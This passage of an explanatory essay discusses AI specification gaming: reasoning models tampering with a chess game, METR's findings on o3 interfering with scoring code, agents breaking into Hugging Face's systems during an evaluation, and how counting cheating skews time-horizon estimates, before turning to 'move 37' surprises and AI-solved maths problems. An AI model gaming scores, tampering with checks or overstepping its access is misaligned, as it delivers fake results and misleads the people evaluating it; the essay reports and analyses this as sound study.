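Language models also find exploits. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told models to beat a very strong chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models trained to reason at length tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay their opponent. Older models generally did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

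The result was recorded as a win, but nobody who wanted a game of chess would accept it. The scoring trick that beat KataGo was similar in that respect. Bondarenko and colleagues weren't training the models, so the experiment can't have reinforced the tampering. The tendency must have come from earlier training, the way the models interpreted the instruction, or both.

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, found similar behaviour in its own tests. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that raised their scores by interfering with the scoring instead of improving their work. OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of attempts at one group of research tasks and in under 1% of attempts at a larger group of software tasks. METR suspects the difference is partly because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks, which makes exploits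 much easier to find.

METR also asked o3 whether this kind of behaviour followed the user's intentions, and it answered no ten times out of ten. The seekers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game had no information about what the designers wanted, so they couldn't have distinguished surfing from fair play. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about fair play and can often describe the intended solution. Its exploits therefore can't always result from not knowing the goal, and clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent them.

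In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), METR found that the agents were looking for information about a check that OpenAI never ran, so this case also concerned a score.

Exploits can also distort measurements of ability. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in three, cheats in four and fails in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluators discard the attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. At 30%, the tasks are beyond the model's time horizon, but at 70% they are within it.

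METR faced this choice in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. From the same attempts, it estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. METR doesn't consider the figures robust, and it regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

The right way to count cheating depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how much finished work the model will deliver should count cheating as failure. That may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model obtains a high score, which is what its training rewarded. METR has to decide which solutions are exploits to choose among the three figures, so that decision affects the result before anyone asks whether a solution is creative.

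### Are "move 37 moments" now common?

According to a summary by the Egyptian news site El Balad, the Wall Street Journal wrote in August 2026 that surprises like move 37, once extraordinary, had become familiar in fields from medicine to engineering and programming. The summary gives no specific examples.

In her more sober history of AlphaGo's successors, Dean reports that general methods descended from AlphaGo improved YouTube's video compression and the use of memory on chips by about 4% each. Versions specialised for one problem brought gains of 5 to 30% in areas such as chip layout and sorting. She agrees with the DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "a very, very simple program", in the sense that it combined methods already fairly standard.

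Her figures show that ten years of applying AlphaGo's approach elsewhere brought mostly moderate improvements. They don't refute the newspaper, because the size of a gain, whether 4% or 30%, doesn't show how original the idea behind it was. According to the title of 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), one of AlphaGo's main authors takes the harsher view that language models still haven't learned the essence of move 37.

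The mathematical results since September support the newspaper's claim better than the evidence it had in August. Hindustan Times counts hundreds of long-standing open problems that people have solved with AI in that time. Still, people can be surprised that a machine solved a problem at all, or they can be surprised by the idea it used. Keating had never expected to see the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime, yet the proof contained many familiar ideas. Commentators in Seoul already knew that AlphaGo could beat Lee, since it had won the first game, but they were astonished by where it put the stone on move 37.

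Mathematicians are now often surprised by what the machines can do. It is much harder to count how often a new idea surprises them, because someone first has to understand the proof well enough to find the idea. Go players could see move 37 at once and argue about it the same evening, while mathematicians are still trying to turn 17 million lines of Lean into a readable explanation.
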